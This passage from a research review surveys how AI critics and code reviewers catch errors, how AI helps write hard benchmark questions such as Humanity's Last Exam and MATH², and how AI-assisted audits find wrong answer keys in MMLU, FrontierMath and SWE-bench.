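A critic has to say whether each answer is flawed and, if so, what the flaw is. Recchia and colleagues found that, on the graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but much worse at naming the error. A rater who has to check a critique gets little use from it unless it names the error.

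The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. Expert programmers' descriptions of what was wrong with an argument matched the reference description 60% of the time overall, but only 26% of the time in these cases. Part of that drop could be disagreement rather than oversight, since experts may describe such faults differently. A test that checks only a critic's final verdict would miss this kind of faulty reasoning.

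Several of the sets were already nearly too easy to test the best models when they came out. On the medical questions, nearly all the models outperformed a single clinician, who named the flaw only 34% of the time. Lojban was the only set on which all the models did much worse than the experts, who named 87% of the flaws. Recchia and colleagues argue that the easier sets are still useful for testing whether help lets a weaker judge do better.

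### Newer reviewers of code and proofs

CriticGPT is out of date as a measure of what AI reviewers can do. It saw only short pieces of code and could not run them. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that the earlier approach was not suitable for deployment. Their own reviewer can read a whole code repository and run programs, and in their tests it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms with this access than without it. They deliberately gave up some recall because developers stop using a tool that bothers them too often. Within OpenAI, developers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that many of the comments are useful, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses.

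Two studies from November 2026 measure how often AI reviewers miss bugs, and both find that they miss many. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches, or proposed code changes, that had all passed a benchmark's tests. Stricter tests and a manual check showed that 55 were wrong. The best model, at its high effort setting, still accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected wrong patches 41% of the time and correct ones 9% of the time, and most of their rejections of wrong patches named the actual defect. Their objections therefore deserve attention, but their approval is weak evidence that a patch works.

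Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured how many more defective programs an AI reviewer catches when it reads the same code repeatedly. The code had passed the visible tests, and hidden tests determined which programs were defective. One reading caught 10.7% of the defective programs. Eight readings caught 30.0% but also flagged 16.0% of the correct ones. Pooling 20 readings by three groups of models caught 48.2% of the defective programs and flagged 36.0% of the correct ones. These newer models therefore still show the tradeoff between missed and invented bugs that McAleese and colleagues found.

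The reviewers may not be at fault for some of these misses, because they can hardly be expected to catch a departure from a requirement that nobody wrote down. Shen and colleagues found that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behavior that the failing test checks. Dong looked at 57 defective programs that the first three groups of models never flagged, and two AI raters judged that the specification left the expected result open in 44 of them. Both studies tested the AI reviewer without a human, so neither updates CriticGPT's comparison of a person, a critic and the two working together.

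*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that developers who use AI code reviewers at work still screen the comments before passing them to a colleague, both to remove wrong ones and to avoid friction. More than half also give the AI reusable instructions about what their team expects.

How well AI critiques of proofs work depends heavily on the mathematics. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI check flagged 29 errors in AI-written proofs of geometric propositions, and two mathematically trained experts confirmed 26 of them. In the other three, the checker had compared the proof with a longer published one and flagged a missing case that the proposition did not require. Research-level work is harder. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) reports that a structured checking procedure raised an AI grader's agreement with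 human evaluation of code used in proofs from 54.2% to only 63.3%.

When an AI review of a whole scientific paper raises a concern that no human reviewer raised, the human reviewers may have missed a real flaw. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), which compares AI comments on 20 computer architecture papers with those of human reviewers, counts every such concern as a false alarm. By this count, papers on which the AI recovered more of the human comments also tended to have more false alarms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, and several were impressed that the AI had read the papers' code. One said that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code to find the problem, and that if the code was correct, the paper's core data were wrong.

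## Writing hard questions with AI help

An AI system can help write test questions as an opponent, a co-author or an author. As an opponent, it attempts each draft question, and the organizers keep only the ones it gets wrong. As a co-author, it suggests drafts, which people accept, edit or reject. As an author, it writes the whole question, and people or other models check it. Many projects mix these roles.

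### Writing against an opponent

In *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), paid online workers tried to write questions that a model would answer incorrectly. Each worker read a short Wikipedia passage, wrote a question about it and highlighted the answer. A model then answered the same question. If its answer overlapped enough with the worker's, it counted as correct and the worker tried again. The researchers set the threshold low (a word-overlap score of 40%) so that a worker could not succeed just because the model answered "New York City" instead of "New York". Workers earned $2 for a set of up to five questions that beat the model.

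The researchers ran the contest with three models of increasing strength and collected 12,000 questions with each. Workers beat the weakest model, BiDAF, 59.4% of the time and the strongest, RoBERTa, 44.0% of the time. Compared with SQuAD, an older set of questions written without a model to beat, questions written against any of the three relied more on paraphrase, background knowledge and combining several facts, so a model could less often answer by matching words. The longest run of words that a question shares with its passage averages three words in SQuAD and two in the questions written against RoBERTa. Dynabench, an online platform launched in 2020, offers this kind of contest for several language tasks.

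*Humanity's Last Exam* used the same idea with specialists in place of online workers:

1. The organizers' software screened each draft against six models, or four if it included an image. A question with an exact answer had to defeat them all, but a multiple-choice question could survive one correct answer, since a model may guess. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed.
2. One to three reviewers scored each of these questions from 0 to 5 and suggested improvements.
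3. The organizers and a smaller group of trained reviewers chose the best questions. They published 2,500 and kept others private, to detect models that had merely been fitted to the public ones.

Phan and colleagues offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, and contributors with more accepted questions were listed earlier.

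The reviewers' instructions gave an estimated time of three to five minutes per review. Even at that pace, reviewing 13,000 questions one to three times each would take 650 to 3,250 hours. In a few minutes, a reviewer can see that a question is vague or has no single answer, but can rarely find out that a specialist's answer is wrong.

### How the filter concentrates wrong answers

Keeping only the draft questions that a model gets wrong raises the share with wrong answer keys, and the increase is large when the model is strong. Suppose contributors write 100 drafts, 10 of which have wrong keys. The model correctly answers 80% of the 90 sound drafts, so 18 of those remain. If the model's answer never matches a wrong key, all 10 faulty drafts remain too. The finished test then has 28 questions, 10 of which (36%) have wrong keys.

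In general, if *w* is the share of drafts with a wrong key and *a* is the model's accuracy on sound drafts, the faulty share of the finished test is

*w* / [*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*)].

With the same 100 drafts, the share grows quickly as the model improves:

| Model's accuracy on sound drafts | Sound items kept | Faulty items kept | Faulty share of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 10 | 18% |
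| 80% | 18 | 10 | 36% |
| 90% | 9 | 10 | 53% |
| 95% | 4.5 | 10 | 69% |
| 99% | 0.9 | 10 | 92% |

The assumption that the model never matches a wrong key makes these figures somewhat too high. If the author's mistake is a common one, the model may make it too, and the filter rejects the faulty draft as too easy. If the 80% model matches three of the 10 wrong keys, seven faulty items remain among 25, or 28%. The table also holds the drafts fixed, but real contributors write harder questions as models improve. That maintains the supply of sound items, but authors are also more likely to make mistakes on harder questions.

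*Beat the AI* has data that fit this arithmetic. For the questions set aside for testing, three other workers each tried to find the answer. If none of them matched the author's answer, the researchers counted the question as unanswerable and removed it. The stronger the opponent, the more questions failed this check:

| Opponent | Drafts that beat it | Of these, questions that failed the human check | Share of all drafts that did both |
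|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 12.1% | 7.2% |
| BERT | 47.1% | 14.6% | 6.9% |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 17.4% | 7.6% |

The last column, the product of the other two, is nearly constant. Workers seem to have written bad questions at about the same rate each time, while the stronger models removed more of the good ones. The figures are rough because some questions that failed the check were probably sound but too hard for three non-specialists. Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that their check inevitably discards some valid questions.

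Such a check can still be well worth doing. Suppose somebody solves each of the 28 items without seeing the key, and reaches the key's answer on 90% of the sound items and 10% of the faulty ones. Keeping only the matches leaves about 16 sound items and one faulty one, so the faulty share drops from 36% to 6%. Finding a checker this good is hard when a question was meant to be too difficult for nearly everyone. A reviewer who looks only at the wording would leave the faulty share at 36%. Besides the audits of their exam, Phan and colleagues invited the public to report errors after its release.

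### Hard for the wrong reasons

A sound question may also be hard only for the model used as the opponent. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and their errors are independent. If the organizers keep only the 40 questions that the first model missed, the first model scores zero on the resulting test and the second scores about 60%. Readers would think the second model was far better, even though the two are equally good.

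Phan and colleagues reduced this risk by screening questions with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their first results suggest that this worked reasonably well, since the questions were also hard for a model that took no part in the screening. That model, xAI's Grok 2, scored 3.0% on the finished exam, while the four models that screened every question scored between 2.7% and 8.0%. (Those four did not all score zero because a model's answers vary from one run to the next.)

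Another easy way to write a question that a model fails is to ask for an obscure fact. The exam's reviewers could accept difficult trivia, including a handful of questions about films and television, although they generally looked for questions that demand "a high level of human intelligence". The organizers also ran models with web search on the questions, manually checked those that a model could answer only by searching, and removed the ones whose answers were easy to find. They still allowed answers buried in a book or a research paper. A question that depends on one sentence in one monograph could therefore pass every stage, even though it measures what a model has read more than how well it reasons.

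The second group of reviewers gave low scores to questions that were difficult only because they needed a calculator or a computer program. The screening models had no such tools, and these questions would have been easy for models that did. Phan and colleagues say in their instructions that a question is not necessarily good just because models get it wrong.

### Drafts that people refine

Writing a question that a model gets wrong takes many attempts, and an AI co-author can suggest starting points. *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) gave online workers a "generative annotation assistant". The worker highlighted an answer in a Wikipedia passage, and the assistant suggested a question. The worker could use the question, edit it, ask for another or ignore it. In some versions the assistant suggested the answer as well. A separate model tried to answer the finished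 question, and workers earned a bonus if it failed. Three other workers checked every question.

| Help for the worker | Median time per question | Questions that were valid and fooled the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 seconds | 1.86% |
| Suggested questions (nine versions) | 53.6 to 72.1 seconds | 2.25% to 6.30% |
| Suggested questions and answers (six versions) | 38.5 to 57.6 seconds | 2.90% to 9.53% |

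The fastest version of the AI help cut the time by 37%, and a different version, the most effective, raised the success rate fivefold. Suggesting questions alone often saved no time, and several versions slowed workers down. The best compromise took 44.2 seconds per question and fooled the model 9.46% of the time. By the researchers' measure, the time spent per successful question fell from 81 minutes to 11.

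That version suggested questions that the opposing model had already answered wrongly. Many such suggestions are bad questions, because a model is likely to miss a question that makes no sense. The researchers chose them anyway because they expected that fixing a flawed but difficult question would be easier than making a clear, easy one difficult. The results support this expectation, at least for simple questions about a passage that everyone can read. However, the success rates depend on the checkers, who agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.46 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement).

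Workers could also submit questions that the model answered correctly. This avoids concentrating wrong keys in the final set. If the organizers keep all 100 drafts in the earlier example, the share with wrong keys stays at 10%. However, most of the questions are then easy for the model.

For mathematics, Shah, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions*, made drafts harder by combining two unrelated skills. They started from MATH, a widely used set of competition-style problems, and had a model sort the problems into 114 skills. One of their questions shows the procedure:

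1. The program draws two skills, in this case "recursive functions and sequences" and "multiplication and division", with three sample problems for each. A model confirms that the skills are different enough.
2. GPT-4 writes a question that should require both. A sequence begins with *a*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and continues with *a*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = 2*a*<sub>*n*</sub> + *n*. What is the product of its first five terms?
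3. The model tries to solve the draft while looking for reasons to give up, such as missing information or a contradiction. It does not see the names of the skills this time.
4. The model checks the draft against seven criteria, for example that it has a single exact answer, and the program takes a majority of four verdicts.
5. The model solves the question four more times. If all four answers differ, the program discards the question as probably ambiguous.
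6. A graduate student in computer science checks the question and the solution, and tries to improve both.

GPT-4's draft was sound but dull. Solving it meant finding the terms 1, 3, 8, 19 and 42 and multiplying them to get 19,152. The human reviewer changed the sequence to *a*<sub>1</sub> = 2 and *a*<sub>*n*</sub> = 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> + *n* for later terms, and asked for the base-2 logarithm of the average of the first 50 terms, rounded down. This takes less work than it appears to, because an estimate of the average is enough. The powers of two add up to almost exactly 2<sup>50</sup>, and the rest of the sum is tiny in comparison. Since 50 lies between 2<sup>5</sup> and 2<sup>6</sup>, the average lies between 2<sup>44</sup> and 2<sup>45</sup>, so the answer is 44. One leading model gave up because of the calculation, and another made a bad approximation.

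A model that can run code would solve the revised question with one line of code, and the question no longer needs recursion because the new formula gives each term directly. Shah and colleagues also print a version in which each term depends on the one before.

The models tended to make questions difficult by lengthening the arithmetic, and the reviewers revised them to require a mathematical insight instead. One draft asked for the sum of the smallest and largest prime divisors of 15<sup>4</sup> + 16<sup>4</sup>, which a model can just calculate. The reviewer asked instead for the sum of the two smallest prime divisors of 23<sup>17</sup> + 17<sup>17</sup>. That number is too long to work out by hand, but anyone who knows that it must be divisible by 23 + 17 = 40 can quickly find that the two primes are 2 and 5.

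The finished test, MATH², has 210 questions. Every model did worse on it than on MATH:

| Model | MATH | MATH² | Square of the MATH score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 85.5% | 76.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.9% | 64.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 60.3% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 49.5% | 51.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.9% | 42.4% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.1% | 39.5% | 38.6% |

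Most of the scores are close to the square of the MATH score. Shah and colleagues suggest that if a model applies a typical skill correctly 80% of the time, it should apply two unrelated skills correctly about 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. The pattern would then mean that the questions do need two skills. But the reviewers often selected questions that models had answered wrongly, so part of the drop may come from the same kind of filtering as in *Beat the AI*.

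People still changed 59 of the questions and 97 of the solutions, and only 80 of the 210 items appear exactly as a model wrote them. Some solutions needed changing only because the question had changed, but others contained wrong reasoning. In one rejected draft, the equation could hold only if the sine of an angle were 2 or −2, which is impossible. The model substituted the nearest possible values, 1 and −1, and gave an answer anyway.

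### Models as authors

Without a human reviewer, something else must catch mistakes like this. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, had models write English questions for American schools. The model drafts a question and is then told, in the same conversation, to attack its draft. A separate AI evaluator scores the result. In the final run, the evaluator passed 97.8% of the 9,074 questions.

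Chen and colleagues then had models from three other companies score a sample of 390 questions without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. These models agreed with the evaluator about which questions to reject only slightly more than chance would predict, with a kappa of about 0.13, and they agreed with each other no better. Kappa tends to be low when nearly everything passes, so this does not show that the questions are bad, but it does show that the 97.8% pass rate reflects the evaluator as much as the questions. No students had answered the questions.

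Fill-in-the-blank questions gave the most trouble because the answer key has to list every word that a good teacher would accept, whereas in multiple choice the model decides which answers are available. When the researchers added rules against listing too many words, the models began leaving out correct ones, and rules against omissions made them list too many.

In *ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026), an author model tries to write a mathematics question that exactly one of two solver models gets right. Other models' answers show whether it succeeded, so no judge has to decide whether the question is good. The author model first asks both solvers four trial questions and sees their answers, then writes a final question. A third model solves that question three times, and if its answers agree, that answer serves as the answer key.

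In one session the solvers were a small model with 3 billion parameters and a large one with 27 billion. Both could find the remainder when 2023<sup>2023</sup> is divided by 100. But when the author asked how many eight-letter strings of A, B and C never contain "AB", the small model answered 1,393 and the large one correctly answered 2,584. After it tried one more question, which both got right, the author returned to the small model's weakness and asked how many six-letter strings of A, B, C and D never contain "AB". The large model correctly answered 2,911 and the small one answered 2,397, so the author succeeded.

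Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best question writer, hit the target in 44.9% of 1,900 sessions. Without the trial questions, its rate fell to 16.3%, and nearly all the questions that missed were too easy. Sessions succeeded least often when both solvers were strong, the case where test makers most need new questions. Pratt and colleagues use these rates to compare models as question writers.

A badly worded question could also split the two solvers, so a success may not reflect a real difference in ability. In 91% of Gemini's successes, the solver that answered correctly was also the stronger one overall. Replacing the model that supplies the answer key with one from another company changed no author's success rate by more than 0.6 percentage points. Both results suggest most questions were sound, although no person checked them.

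### Writing a question one cannot answer

Shah and colleagues found that models sometimes wrote correct, interesting questions that they failed to solve. GPT-4 Turbo drafted 116 of the 210 questions in MATH² but answered only about half of all 210 correctly. Pratt and colleagues, however, argue that writing a question of a chosen difficulty takes all the skill needed to answer it, and more.

It is easy to write a hard question if the writer doesn't have to supply the answer. Anyone can type a random 1,000-digit number and ask for its prime factors. A test question also needs a correct answer and some reason to think the difficulty is genuine. In MATH², people corrected the solutions where necessary. Sometimes a writer can work backwards, for example by multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors. The writer then knows the answer without being able to solve the problem, but few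 subjects allow this, and the resulting questions all test much the same thing.

Pratt and colleagues' method does not remove this limit. It counts a question as a success only if one of the two solvers answers it correctly, so every successful question is one that an existing model can already answer. For a question that no current model can answer, the answer key still has to come from a construction like the one with the primes or, as with the question about the hummingbird's tendons, from a person who knows the subject.

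## Finding wrong answer keys with AI help

Many wrong answer keys get past a test's reviewers, and filtering for difficulty raises their share, so someone has to audit the finished test. Strong models have greatly reduced the work, because auditors can start with the questions where a model's answer differs from the key.

### How an audit works

EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a typical wrong answer key in MMLU, a set of exam questions. The question is what happens to US net exports and GDP when the country imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both fall. Twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, and they were right. If the system costs $500, net exports fall by $500 and consumption rises by $500, so GDP, which includes both, doesn't change.

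Most audits follow roughly these steps:

1. Several models solve each item without seeing the key.
2. A program collects the items on which their answers differ from the key.
3. An AI system explains the suspected fault in each of these items, ideally with something a person can check, such as the sum above or a passage in a paper.
4. Experts adjudicate. They decide whether the item is faulty or the models are mistaken.
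5. The experts repair each faulty item, or remove it if they can't, and the organizers score the models again.

A question can be faulty even when its key is right. Truong, in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, also lists ambiguous questions and grading problems, such as a grader that rejects "4.00" when the key says "4". In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited medical exam questions. It saw only the question, the choices and the key, picked its own answer, and then rated the key. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined all 136 flagged questions and upheld 125 of the flags. Only 22 of those 125 questions had plainly wrong keys, while 63 were ambiguous, 37 had a second answer that was just as defensible, and three were out of date.

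Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually faulty, and recall is the share of all faulty items that are flagged. Liang Yue and Eric Vance's MMLU audit provides unusually good data on both. They ran twelve models from three companies on 5,406 questions and flagged the 69 on which all twelve gave the same answer and the key gave another. The key was wrong in 63 cases and the other six remain unresolved, so precision is at least 91%. To measure recall, they used 85 wrong keys that an earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had corrected. All twelve models disputed the key in only 34 of these cases, a recall of 40%.

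Those 69 flags were precise because Yue and Vance required twelve models to agree. A single model looking for errors can do much worse. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examines a widely shared claim that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, looked at a few of them. The first was a paper's claim that its simulations match observations of galaxies. Torrey found this perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and therefore not an error. Durrett complains that the project has made people spend their time fixing the AI's errors. Benchmark organizers who acted on such flags without checking them would have a worse problem, because they would replace correct answer keys with wrong ones.

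### Estimating how many errors remain

To estimate recall, experts have to check some of the unflagged items. Suppose an AI system flags 70 of 270 items and the experts confirm that 50 of those are faulty. They then check 40 of the 200 unflagged items at random and find two faulty ones. That is a rate of 5%, so the 200 unflagged items probably include about 10 faulty ones. The test would then have about 60 faulty items, of which the AI system flagged 50, for a recall of about 83%.

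This estimate is rough, because finding two faults in such a sample is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with anywhere from 2 to 31 faults among the 200 items. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 62% to 96%. Checking more of the unflagged items narrows the range.

A second method, which ecologists use to count fish, compares two separate searches. The twelve models unanimously disputed 40% of the known wrong keys. If they dispute the same share of all wrong keys in MMLU, the 63 they caught imply a total of about 63/0.4, or 158, among the 5,406 questions. The two searches together found 114 (the 85 known errors and 29 new ones), which would leave about 44 undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent, but an error that is obvious to experts is probably obvious to models too. That would make the overlap between the searches too large and the estimated total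 too low.

Both methods also assume that whoever checks an item will recognize any fault in it. That assumption can fail badly on very hard questions, as it seems to have done with FrontierMath.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI launched the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 with problems from more than 60 mathematicians. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity, according to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). Epoch AI then arranged second reviews of a random sample of problems, and these found errors in about 1 in 20. Besiroglu and colleagues compared this with the error rates of other major benchmarks and said they would expand the reviews and the rewards for reporting errors.

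On May 11, 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. A month later it released version 2. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the numbers of corrected and removed problems, from which the rest of this table follows:

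| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Tier 4, which contains the research-level problems, had nearly the same error rate as the lower tiers, but its errors were harder to fix. Epoch AI removed seven of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 and only five of the 128 in the lower tiers.

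One in 20 is far below 42%. Part of the difference may come from problems that Epoch AI added after the launch. But the first sample was random, so the more likely explanation is that the second reviewers missed most of the errors. If 42% of the problems they sampled were faulty, they caught about one error in eight. That is not surprising, since a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve, and a reviewer who is convinced by the author's solution hasn't solved the problem independently.

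Models can solve such problems repeatedly. Their disagreement with a key is especially informative on FrontierMath because the answers are mostly large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, which a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing. When several models arrive at the same 12-digit number and the key has a different one, luck is not a plausible explanation for their agreement, though they may all have misread the question in the same way.

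Epoch AI stated that most of the flags seemed valid, but its notice and changelog do not give a more exact precision. The published numbers give some information about recall. By May, the AI had flagged about a third of the 350 problems, or about 117, but 147 turned out to have errors, so at least 30 of those had not been flagged by then. The review was still going on, so the AI may have flagged some of them later, or people may have found them during the human review. The final count may also include errors that Epoch AI would not have called fatal.

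Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores are higher on version 2 and that the ranking of models is similar. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Version 1 could hardly have produced such scores, because a model that solved everything would have scored 58% if every error made the right answer count as wrong.

### Science questions

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* in July 2025. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the method as combining human review and AI analysis. FutureHouse estimated that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only questions in these fields.

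One of its examples asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The keyed answer is oganesson. Scientists have made only a few atoms of it, it is predicted to be solid, and papers listing the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A stubborn author could still defend the key, because oganesson is in the same column of the periodic table as the noble gases and nothing in that column is rarer.

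An audit's result depends heavily on how it treats such cases. After FutureHouse published its figure of 29%, Phan and colleagues estimated that about 18% of the biology, chemistry and health items were faulty. Their estimate would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to call an item faulty, a stricter rule that they consider close to FutureHouse's. So a good part of the gap between 29% and 18% probably comes from how much disagreement each audit required.

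Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions of the exam. Outside experts judged each item's question, answer and written rationale separately. Several models also tried each question eight times, and in-house experts weighed both kinds of evidence. They confirmed an item only if they had positive reasons to think it correct, not just because they found no errors. They confirmed 668 items without changes.

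For items that seemed fixable, two teams of experts each proposed a repair without seeing the other's, and models suggested more. The in-house experts then chose or combined the proposals, producing 1,143 repaired items. The remaining 689 are unsettled and may be sound. Many are in fields such as engineering and the humanities, where Zhai and colleagues often could not verify an answer and did not attempt repairs.

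Many of the 1,143 repairs fixed only the rationale, which does not affect a model's score, so fewer than 1,143 keys were wrong. The score changes suggest how many repairs did affect scores. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the text-only items whose question or answer changed, and 10 points on the whole text-only set. If its results on the other items stayed about the same, the changed items make up about a quarter of the set. The same calculation gives a similar share for the other models. This share is well above the 15.4% of public questions on which Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the key.

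Some of the repairs are also open to dispute. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. One question is how often the second model accepts when both are the same model. The original answer was less than always, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently when drafting than when checking. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to always, which is correct for the algorithm in theory. An engineer who had seen a real system reject some of its own drafts could reasonably prefer the original answer.

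When Zhai and colleagues repaired badly worded questions, models' stated confidence in their answers rose by about 2 to 11 points. Low confidence could therefore give auditors an easy way to find unclear questions, although models may also be unsure because a question is hard.

### Programming tasks

In programming benchmarks, a set of tests serves as the answer key. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real open-source projects, and in each one a model must fix a reported problem in the code. Three software engineers had checked every task before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. The audit found serious faults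 in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

In one task, the tests try to load a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the task description. A model can fix the reported problem and still fail because it chose a different name. In another task, the description covers only one of three problems that the original programmers fixed together, but the tests check all three.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. Nobody audited the 362 tasks outside that difficult group. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which it then audited with more help from AI.

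In this second audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter read the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests for 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as potentially broken. Two separate reviews followed. In the first, AI agents ran tests and inspected the code several times, and a researcher read their summaries and judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken. In the second, five engineers examined each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken. The filter's precision was therefore 70% by the first review and 87% by the second.

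The engineers had to form their own view of a task before they could see the AI's analysis. This is a sensible precaution against over-reliance, and it makes their verdicts better evidence about the filter than if they had started with the AI's explanation. The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all 731 tasks, and the AI agents in 4.1%. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, since nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks.

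### Errors that raise scores

An audit that starts from items where models disagree with the answer key can miss every item where they agree with a wrong key. Most of its corrections restore points the models deserved, so it will tend to raise scores, possibly too far, because the models keep the undeserved points from the items it missed.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, 10 of them with wrong keys. A model correctly answers 72 of the 90 questions with correct keys. On the other 10, it gives the right answer six times, repeats the key's mistake twice, and makes a different mistake twice. Its score is 72 + 2 = 74, but with correct keys it would be 72 + 6 = 78. Auditing only the questions on which the model and the key disagree fixes eight keys but leaves the two shared mistakes. The score becomes 72 + 6 + 2 = 80, so the audit replaces a four-point underestimate of the model's ability with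 a two-point overestimate.

Using several models helps somewhat. If one model disputes a wrong key that another model matched, fixing the key lowers the second model's score. But Yue and Vance looked only at keys that all twelve models disputed, so their corrections cannot lower any of the twelve scores. Models also share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Garg, 2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time.

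A model may also match a faulty key because it has seen the key before. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that should have been nearly impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called edit_only that the description never mentions. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. An audit of only GPT-5.2's failures would have missed this task.

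SWE-bench Pro probably has many more such cases. The best pass rate OpenAI quotes is 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some have tests that are too lenient, and in others the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. The filter could catch some of these because it examined models' attempts and tests on every task, not just the failed ones.

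The audits differ in how far they looked beyond disputed items:

| Audit | Items examined | Final decision | Undisputed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse, chemistry and biology | Answers checked against the literature | Experts with AI tools | Not excluded |
| Zhai and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam* | All 2,500 | Experts | All checked |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | Engineers | Not checked |
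| OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro | 286 tasks flagged by an AI filter | A researcher with AI agents, and engineers separately | Only if flagged |
| Yue and Vance, MMLU | 69 keys that all twelve models disputed | Researchers | Not checked, but 85 known errors gave a measure of recall |
| *From Small to Large*, medicine | 552 that models missed or disagreed on, and 60 that all solved | AI auditor and second reviewer | 60 checked |

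Of these studies, only the medical one checked a random sample of questions that every model had answered in line with the key. The auditor found no faults in the 60 questions. This is only somewhat reassuring, because even a perfect auditor could find none in a sample that size if as many as 5% of all such questions were faulty. The auditor was also a language model, and if twelve models agree with a wrong key, a thirteenth may well agree too. Human experts would have been a better check.

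The audit by Zhai and colleagues is the best evidence on whether corrections raise scores only because of where auditors look. They examined every item, so a model could lose points as well as gain them, yet all seven models in their results table gained between 8 and 11.5 points on the full text-only set. On this exam, at least, most scoring errors counted against the models. That makes sense, because the organizers had rejected questions when the screening models matched the key, even if the key was wrong. On MMLU, which was not filtered this way, more of the wrong keys may raise models' scores.

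Models proposed some of the repairs to the exam's keys, and although experts made the final choice, they may have leaned towards answers that models had already given. In that case, part of the gain would come from bringing the keys closer to the models' answers rather than to the truth. Having experts write their own answers before seeing any model's would reduce this risk.

Corrections usually change the scores much more than the ranking. Correcting the exam broke a tie between two of the seven models but otherwise left their order unchanged. In the medical study, removing all 125 flagged questions raised every model's score by two to three points and changed the order only by breaking a tie between two models. Good models usually all lose the same point when a key is wrong, so anyone who only wants to know which model is best can tolerate quite a few errors.

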